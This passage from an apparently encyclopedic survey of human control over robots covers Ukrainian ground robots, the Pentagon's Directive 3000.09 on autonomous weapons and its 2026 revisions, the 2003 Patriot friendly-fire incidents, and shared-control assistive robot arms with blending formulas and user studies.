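Supporters pointed out that Johnson had already killed five people and was still threatening to kill more. Most people would have accepted a shot from a police marksman, and supporters saw the robot as just another way to deliver the same force. Critics replied that the robot weakened the case for killing him. Police may generally kill to stop an immediate threat, but waiting is safer when no officer has to go near a cornered man. Critics also asked why a robot that could deliver a bomb could not have delivered tear gas, and worried that police would find it easier to kill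 from a distance. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous it would have been to wait, which depends on what Johnson could still have done from where he was. Bryson's argument that a robot has no self to defend does not settle this, because the officers who sent it were trying to protect people's lives.

Whether a person was in control is therefore a separate question from whether that person was right to act as they did. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors struggled with the second question in 2022, when it voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

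### Ukraine, where the link is the weak point

The war in Ukraine has pushed designers to give robots more to do by themselves. Aerial drones have made driving near the front so dangerous that armies now send robots with food and ammunition instead. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count of 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs. The count comes from a scheme that awards units points towards new equipment for each successful mission, which gives them a reason to report successes. It does not show how many robots failed on the way.

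Robots still account for no more than 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). A platoon commander in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says wounded soldiers do not always agree to ride on one. The robots are slow, and much of their route is in the open. His side can lose three or four robots in a week, each costing from about $1,000 to $64,000.

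Most of these robots are teleoperated, and losing the link can end the mission. In Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește 25.000 de roboți de luptă pe front*, a Romanian news report, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communications the most important problem and the hardest to solve. He says a robot that loses its control channel either stops or becomes uncontrollable. Stopping is usually the safe choice beside a bomb, but it leaves a supply robot exposed to drone attack. Russian jammers can drown the signal in radio noise, and hills can block it, more often for ground vehicles than for aircraft. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Both can be right, since a ground robot may resist jamming better and still lose its signal behind a ridge.

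A robot that drives itself depends less on the link to its operator. In October 2026 Ukraine's Lava regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route near Kharkiv, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Before the mission, a separate system travelled the route and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. During the run, software used the robot's cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles, and worked out the steering. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each stretch. The robot drove itself for 93% of the way, and the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN and UA.News omit this takeover and write that the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without intervention. All three accounts rely on the regiment's own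 statements.

The commander of the regiment's robot battalion says that the operator's job has changed from driver to dispatcher. This is supervisory control. The robot did not choose the destination or the cargo, and its operational autonomy applies to a road that another machine has already scanned. A shell crater that appears after the scan would be much harder for the cameras to handle than a parked vehicle that the software has seen many times.

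The regiment eventually wants one operator to supervise several vehicles, which would end the one-to-one staffing that Shay described. If an operator had five robots on the road and each independently needed help 7% of the time, two or more would need help at once only about 4% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because it treats a share of the distance as a share of the time, and because a jammer could cut off all five robots at once, leaving the operator unable to help any of them.

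Some armed robots now help their operators find, track and aim at targets. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) describes the DevDroid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, which an operator controls from a tablet. Its software can flag any movement in view or look specifically for enemy soldiers, at distances of more than 2,000 feet (600 m). It also tracks targets, and a ballistic computer helps with the aim. SWORDS left the search for targets to a soldier watching a video feed. The DevDroid's operator still controls the weapon, but the software influences which figures they notice first. If it marks a civilian as an enemy soldier, the operator has to catch the error using the same kind of camera that Shay considered inadequate.

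Ukrainian officers say one armed robot held a position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. Kirichenko reports that the robot was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. It replaced the soldiers who would have stood in the trench, but others still had to operate, repair and reload it. The variety of designs makes this support harder. BGR counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian manufacturers, and an officer complains that even the bolts and power connectors differ.

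Larger attacks also depend on operators. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, describes an assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which dozens of ground robots and aerial drones, all with human operators, cleared mines, watched the enemy and fired machine guns. In Operation Vivaldi, an offensive that Ukraine made public in September 2026, robots supported infantry by carrying supplies, breaking through obstacles and evacuating the wounded. Results have been mixed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the 28 robots. Russia also loses many robots, but Ukraine's figures for these losses disagree. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports both the claim of over 4,000 hit that year and the Ukrainian General Staff's total of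 3,213 since 2022.

Manufacturers now claim longer drives. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports the company Tencore's claim that the drive was the first operation of its kind in the world. Katola notes that in an earlier interview the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first, and had not named the unit involved.

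So far, some robots can steer, avoid obstacles, spot possible targets and do part of the aiming, while people still choose the mission and the route, take over when the robot gets stuck, and operate the weapons. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI can automate part of the chain of engagement, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, but that full autonomy is not the aim, according to UNIAN. A supply robot that loses its link can follow its route home, and the worst likely result is a lost robot. For an armed robot, the designer also has to decide whether the gun keeps firing when the link drops. If it stops, the enemy can disarm the robot with a jammer. If it keeps firing, the robot selects targets while nobody can stop it, and in the United States it would need the legal review that applies to autonomous weapons. Jamming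 makes automation useful but also removes the operator's control, so Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high human control is hardest to achieve in an armed robot under jamming.

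## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons

The United States regulates weapons that choose their own targets but does not ban them. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, a standing order that binds the whole Department of Defense. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, called the changes relatively minor and told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

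The directive covers guided missiles and armed robots, but not unarmed machines, mines or cyber weapons. It therefore would not apply to a supply robot, like those in Ukraine, that drove itself to the front. It would apply in full if the robot also carried a machine gun that picked its own targets.

### Three categories

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by what the operator still decides once the weapon is active. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further operator action. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

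People outside the Pentagon often describe the same distinction in terms of a decision "loop". A human is "in the loop" if a person must choose the target before the weapon acts, "on the loop" if the weapon acts unless a person stops it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon acts without either check. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the three categories.

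A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore find, track, identify and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The armed Ukrainian robot that flags enemy soldiers for its operator would fit this description. So do many "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody guides after launch.

Under the directive, the operator may also select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones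 then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or choosing new targets, because the directive does not specify how tightly a group must hold together.

### One drone in three categories

The Altius 600 and 700 are drones made by the American company Anduril. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated swarms. Suppose an army sends an armed Altius to look for tanks in a valley.

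In the simplest arrangement, the operator sees a tank on the drone's video and marks it, and the drone flies into it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon. The army could instead let the drone search the valley alone, find three tanks, rank them and ask which one to attack. The drone would still be semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target.

The army then changes one rule so that the drone attacks the tank it ranks first unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. This makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, although its wings, cameras and recognition software haven't changed. If the radio link fails and the drone continues to choose targets, nobody can stop it, and it is an autonomous weapon without supervision.

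Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would put it in the supervised category. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator has to make the final decision to attack or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous. Both statements come from the manufacturer, and neither is good evidence of how military units set up the drone. Analysts had a similar argument about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya. The Kargu-2's manufacturer says a human operator carries out its strikes, while a United Nations report described forces using it without a data link to the operator.

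The directive's wording makes such cases harder to settle. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do. A drone that could attack by itself but is set to request permission first seems to meet both definitions. The approval rules partly resolve this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Promising to use the 30-second rule only rarely would therefore not spare the army the extra review of the Altius, but buying the drone without any mode meant for autonomous attack would. Commanders may not add such a mode in the field without approval, even if it takes only a change of settings.

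### What counts as human judgment

The Pentagon requires designers to build all these weapons, including the fully autonomous ones, so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this phrase refers to broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

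For example, a naval commander might know that the only ships in a patch of sea are enemy warships. She could send an autonomous weapon there with orders to attack any warship it finds within an hour. She would not see or approve the individual target, but she would have exercised judgment about the place, the time, the kind of target and the risk to anyone else. The quality of that judgment would depend on how much the situation could change in an hour. A fishing boat might enter the area after ten minutes, when she could no longer do anything about it.

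The Department of Defense tries to limit this risk by requiring weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either end the attack or request more input from the operator. An armed robot cut off by a jammer cannot request input, so it would have to end the attack once it reached those limits, but the directive does not require it to stop as soon as it loses the link.

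The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform, report the weapon's status, and provide a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. The armed forces must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and cannot do.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who will determine it. The organisation also considers the requirement that weapons allow for human judgment weaker in the 2023 version, which changed "shall" to "will". A Pentagon official replied that the change only followed the department's style guide.

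The American government defends the vagueness as deliberate. Its 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This is a reasonable argument against a single rule, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a drone operator who has been watching a parked truck for an hour.

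The Pentagon's rule is weaker on who decides what is appropriate. Three senior officials decide for some autonomous weapons, but they do not publish their reasons. For the rest, the decision is part of the ordinary process of buying weapons. The Pentagon could keep the standard flexible and still publish what it considers appropriate for, say, a drone that hunts tanks near a town. Without such examples, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular weapon falls short of the standard. Campaigners prefer to demand "meaningful human control", though Just Security finds that phrase equally ambiguous.

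### Testing and the two reviews

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo hardware and software tests, then trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense wants testers to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and to check the weapon's resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that its makers can quickly reprogram it with new data. When the software changes later, testers must check that the change has not damaged any critical safety feature.

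The directive does not set a maximum failure rate for weapons. Instead, one of the department's under secretaries oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

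| What the officials check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow for it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in how and where forces use the weapon |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
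| Operators | The weapon can keep to the time and area they intend | They have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials can catch different problems at the two stages. At the first, they can reject a design before the department has spent years on it, but they have only plans to judge. At the second, they can look at test results, but by then the department has a finished weapon and strong reasons to use it. Semi-autonomous weapons need the legal review too.

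A weapon that has passed must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating locations, targets, or the enemy's probable countermeasures change substantially. An Altius approved for attacking tanks in a desert would probably need a new review before an army used it against trucks in a city, even if its software stayed the same. It might not need one after a software update that improved its recognition of the same tanks. The directive does not define "substantially", which matters more for software that engineers revise every few weeks than for a missile that stays the same for ten years.

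A working group of Pentagon officials advises weapon developers who are unsure whether they need a review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Horowitz called the group "essentially a clearing house", but he would not comment on particular weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

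### The exemptions, and the Patriot in 2003

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous attack. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and the third is operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Both supervised groups are exempt only if they target materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, which could include jamming an enemy radar.

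The defensive exemptions have a practical case behind them, because incoming missiles leave little time to think and the defender usually knows where they will come from and what they look like. But the Patriot, an American air-defence system that would fit the second exemption when it runs automatically, shows that supervision can fail in these conditions. Patriot crews can approve each launch themselves or let the system fire automatically while they watch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in both modes.

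On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were about to be hit. The jet did not respond to an electronic request for identification. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were in the air. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the jet's path would probably have stopped looking like a missile's.

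The crew launched the missile themselves that day, so a human was in the loop. They had the authority to refuse, but almost no independent information they could use to question the software.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who helped to write the 2012 directive, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched once it was ready. The people were on the loop but did not realise in time that they had to stop the weapon.

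The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it met few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so even rare errors could matter. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms, compared with the nine real ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. A crew trained to trust every alarm would then be wrong roughly three times in ten. Trust that is sensible during heavy missile attacks, when most alarms are real, can therefore be dangerous in a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly flights.

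The directive's requirements for clear controls, realistic tests and training in a weapon's limits address what went wrong with the Patriot. These requirements also apply to exempt weapons, but the three senior officials do not have to check that those weapons meet them. The restriction to materiel also does not fully protect people, because software can misidentify a target. The Patriot's software mistook both crewed aircraft for missiles, which are materiel.

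### Changes and disputes in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, partly over the use of the company's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic considered the technology not yet reliable enough for such weapons and believed humans should make the final decision to use force. This position is stricter than the directive, which permits an autonomous weapon to make that decision if it passes review.

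In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg's reporters saw the unpublished text and described it in June. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, but it anticipates future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

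Pentagon officials have publicly described more human control over autonomous weapons than the department's rules require. One told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Another went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it and includes a category for weapons that attack with no further action by an operator.

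On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could satisfy this definition. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so it leaves open whether the updated directive will keep that standard.

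The memorandum requires the armed forces to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that observers largely see this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Stronger government control over suppliers addresses the government's concern that a supplier could overrule a commander, but not Anthropic's concern that a commander might hand over a decision that the software was not fit to make.

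EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) confirms the date of the memorandum, which puts the deadline at 3 September 2026. Searches of news reports and official websites found no revised directive. The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, still showed the January 2023 version on its official list, *DoW Issuances*, in mid-August, but that was three weeks before the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a text without publicising it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but that duty does not extend to the public.

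Congress has considered writing some of the rules into law. In June, a draft of the Senate's annual defence bill would have banned the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also have required reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. The draft had not yet reached the full Senate when NOTUS described it. A law would be harder for a president to change than a directive. But the draft used the directive's central phrase without defining it, so Human Rights Watch's objection would also apply to the draft.

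On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want it to begin work by 1 October 2027 and to have a nominee for commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise such a command, although according to the planners' memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress does not act. The 2023 directive applies to every part of the department, so the command's autonomous weapons would still need the same reviews unless a revision changes that.

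The Pentagon may struggle to keep up with the oversight it already requires. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so these answers do not prove that anyone broke the directive. But the directive requires such monitoring before an autonomous weapon can pass its second review,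 and the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

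## Assistive arms and exoskeletons that extend a user's abilities

Some people who cannot move their hands eat, drink and pick things up with a robot arm attached to their wheelchair. The most widely deployed model is the Jaco, made by the Canadian company Kinova, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). It has six joints and a three-fingered gripper. To place the gripper, the user must set its position in three directions and its rotation about three axes. A simple joystick controls only two of these six quantities at a time, so the user has to switch between modes. To pick up a cup, they might move the gripper across the table, switch modes to lower it, switch again to turn the wrist, and then go back to correct the position. People who cannot work a joystick have even fewer inputs. Some sip and puff on a tube, and others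 press a switch with their head.

Steering an arm this way can be extremely slow. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) worked with a man who had access to a Kinova arm without automatic functions. He said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The researchers' robot, which computed and carried out the movements itself, took a minute and a half on average.

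According to the 2025 review, users can feel disempowered and vulnerable when a fully autonomous device misinterprets what they want. Many designers therefore choose shared control as a compromise.

### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that one formula covers most earlier methods of helping a person steer. At each moment the robot takes the user's command and the command it has computed itself, and moves according to a weighted average of the two:

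$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot ignores the user's command. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that $\alpha$ should depend on how confident the robot is about the user's goal. On Beer and colleagues' scale, this is assisted teleoperation.

The robot needs to know the goal before it can compute a useful command. A simple method picks whichever object is nearest to the gripper. A better one also uses the path so far: if the user has taken a long detour on the way to an object, that object is probably not the goal. If the robot measures detours by length, the probability of a goal $G$ is

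$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\text{detour}(G)/\ell}$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability before the user moved. The detour is the distance travelled so far, plus the straight-line distance still to go, minus the straight-line distance from the start to the object. The length $\ell$ sets how strongly a detour counts against an object.

Suppose a cup stands 30 cm straight ahead of the gripper, and a bottle stands 40 cm directly to the right of the cup. The user wants the bottle, which is 50 cm from the gripper, and moves the gripper 20 cm towards it. The gripper is now 30 cm from the bottle but only 24 cm from the cup, so the nearest-object method picks the cup. The path suggests the bottle, because it leads straight there but would add a 14 cm detour to a trip to the cup. With $\ell = 10$ cm and equal starting probabilities, the bottle has a probability of about 80%.

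The user now pushes the joystick straight to the right at 10 cm per second, slightly off target because the bottle is also further forward. Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 0 when the two objects are equally likely to 1 when the robot is certain, so a probability of 80% gives 0.6. The table shows what the gripper does, with all speeds in centimetres per second.

| Robot's prediction | $\alpha$ | User's command (right, forward) | Robot's command (right, forward) | Movement (right, forward) |
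|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle (correct) | 0.6 | 10, 0 | 8, 6 | 8.8, 3.6 |
| Cup (wrong) | 0.6 | 10, 0 | −6.6, 7.5 | 0.0, 4.5 |
| Cup (wrong) | 0.2 | 10, 0 | −6.6, 7.5 | 6.7, 1.5 |

When the robot predicts correctly, it corrects most of the error in the user's aim. If it predicts wrongly with the same $\alpha$, the gripper moves straight forward even though the user is pushing the stick to the right. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 lets the user still steer towards the bottle, but it also reduces how much a correct prediction helps.

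Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending cannot leave the arm permanently stuck unless the robot's commands exactly cancel everything the user does. But the arm can still move against the user's wishes. In the second row, if $\alpha$ stays at 0.6 and both commands have the same speed, the gripper gets closer to the cup whatever the user does. The user regains control only if their resistance makes the robot less confident. This happened in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, where people who saw the arm heading for the wrong object quickly pushed the other way, and the robot went back to following them.

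Resisting the robot's pull may not help if its list of goals is incomplete. For example, if the camera detects a bottle and a cup but misses a spoon beside the bottle, the robot may still rate the bottle far above the cup and pull towards the bottle when the user reaches for the spoon. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore bases the robot's share of control on how well the user's movements fit the most likely goal, not just on whether that goal is more likely than the others.

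Averaging can also go wrong when both commands are sensible. If the user steers the arm left around a vase while the robot steers it right, an equal blend sends the arm into the vase. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) made the general objection that two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. The robot has to consider which side the user has chosen before it plans its own movement.

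Researchers still often start from the linear formula, as *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes, but have refined how $\alpha$ changes. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blending to let a person correct a robot carrying out a learned task. It blends horizontal movement, height and rotation separately, so the person can correct the gripper's height and leave its angle to the robot. The person gets more control when their command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when they push harder. Control shifts gradually so the person has time to react. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) avoids continuous blending in a wearable robotic hand whose autonomy varies during the task. Everyone in its main study had two working hands, so the results do not show how much the device would help someone who does not.

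### Helping before the goal is clear

If the robot waits until it is confident, the user has to do the first part of every movement alone, which may also be the hardest. Javdani and colleagues developed a method in which the robot helps while it is still uncertain. It keeps a probability for every possible goal and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{G} P(G \mid \text{path})\; Q_G(a)$$

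Here $Q_G(a)$ is the total cost of making movement $a$ and then finishing the task optimally if $G$ is the goal. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that the robot will learn the true goal right after this movement. As a result, the robot never moves the arm just to find out what the user wants.

In the example, if the cup and the bottle were equally likely targets and the robot minimized the expected distance to the target, the best movement would be almost straight forward, because that brings the gripper closer to both. Under the blending rule above, the robot would give no help here. As the user's path made the bottle more likely, the best movement would turn to the right.

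In a user study, people finished grasping tasks faster and with less input under this method than under blending, but they gave it mixed ratings, possibly because the arm starts moving towards a compromise before the user has shown what they want. This saves time but may look as if the robot is acting without the user's direction. People do not always prefer faster help, and several studies have examined what they do prefer.

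### How much help do users want?

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch objects with a robot arm, for one to two hours a week over three weeks. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier paper on the trial by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a manual or an automatic mode. In manual mode, the person commanded every movement and rotation of the gripper, usually with a trackball and a switch. In automatic mode, the person clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

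The automatic mode took significantly less effort than the manual mode. By the end, both groups needed about the same time, because the manual group had become faster with practice. Yet the automatic group was no more satisfied. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00.

Other researchers have treated this result as stronger than it is. Dragan and Srinivasa cite it as evidence that users preferred the manual mode, but each person used only one mode, so nobody could compare them. The gap of 0.19 is also small compared with the differences between individuals. The manual group felt more competent and adaptable, but the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem, which does not fit the idea that people feel better about themselves when they steer. The study does support the narrower claim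 that saving people effort did not make them more satisfied. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but had liked being in charge.

Users' satisfaction in the automatic group fell as the number of clicks needed to finish a task rose, with a correlation of −0.90, compared with only −0.30 in the manual group. People may forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's, though ten people are too few to be sure.

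Dragan and Srinivasa found that the best amount of help depended on the task's difficulty and the robot's accuracy. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a camera. The researchers compared a timid mode, in which the robot never took over completely, with an aggressive mode, in which it did so once its confidence passed a threshold. On hard tasks, every student was faster in the aggressive mode when the robot's prediction was correct. The timid mode was better when the prediction was wrong. The researchers estimated that the aggressive mode would save time overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

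On easy tasks, some students chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm in the aggressive mode without noticing that it was no longer following them. Someone can therefore feel in control of an arm that is not following their commands, as long as it does what they were about to do anyway. A questionnaire only about whether people felt in control would not distinguish this from actual control.

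Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied people who would have a practical use for a feeding robot. Ten people with limited mobility, aged 28 to 57, came to the laboratory, where a robotic arm fed them pieces of fruit with a fork. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle it should enter the mouth. In three partly autonomous modes, the robot made one of these decisions itself. The researchers also staged errors in some trials, such as a failed attempt to pick up the fruit. Another eight people watched the modes on video and answered questions online.

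Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the levels of autonomy, but with so few people, this does not prove that users have no preference. The comparison was also narrow, because the robot computed and carried out every movement even in the low-autonomy mode. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would rather steer with a joystick, though the experience of the man who needed 45 minutes for a piece of fruit suggests that most would not.

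The six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four. One of the six, who was paralysed from the top of the neck down, wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Each extra question from the robot takes more effort to answer with a breath tube or a head switch than with a finger. The 2025 study *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* points out that people who steer by looking at a screen can give input in only two dimensions, so they have to switch modes to move an arm in three, and that more automation spares them this switching.

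Participants in the feeding study said they would tolerate failed pick-ups about 30% of the time and errors in bringing food to the mouth about 25% of the time. Both figures are well above Dragan and Srinivasa's 16%, probably because the feeding robot always recovered after one more try, while users in the earlier study had to work against the arm. Users have the most reason to prefer a more autonomous robot when giving commands is tiring, the task is hard, and the robot's errors are rare or easy to undo.

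Since these conditions vary, a designer could leave the choice to the user. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how an arm shared control with them, and each settled on a setting. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the amount of help should depend on the situation and the user. *Control Without Control* (2026) proposes adapting the help without a settings menu. The robot acts by itself but adjusts to cues the user gives without issuing a command. This spares the user effort, but someone who does not know which of their movements count as cues may find such a robot hard to stop or redirect.

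### Arms at home and arms controlled by the brain

Since 2024, researchers have taken more of these systems out of the laboratory. A newer feeding robot from the University of Washington served meals to six people with motor impairments in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, who also worked on the project, then used it at home for five days and fed himself ten meals. Unexpected problems were common enough that the users needed to be able to change how much the robot did by itself. A participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 2020 study, at the same university, had suggested a similar approach, in which the robot would work automatically until it failed and then ask him what to do.

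*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day test of a wheeled robot with an arm in the home of a 39-year-old man who had broken his neck 19 years earlier. He cannot move his hands, but his forearm muscles still produce faint electrical signals when he tries to. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each arm pick up these signals, and software matches them to gestures such as bending the wrist back.

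A misread gesture could move the robot when the user did not want it to. The software therefore treats any gesture identified with less than 75% confidence as rest, and sends a command only when at least six of the last eleven readings agree. This adds roughly a quarter to half a second of delay. The robot has three control modes, one for driving and moving the arm, one for the arm and gripper, and one for the wrist. The user can switch modes by voice and tell the robot to line itself up with an object by naming it. The robot also helps him drive between rooms and avoid collisions, but he decides where it goes and what it picks up.

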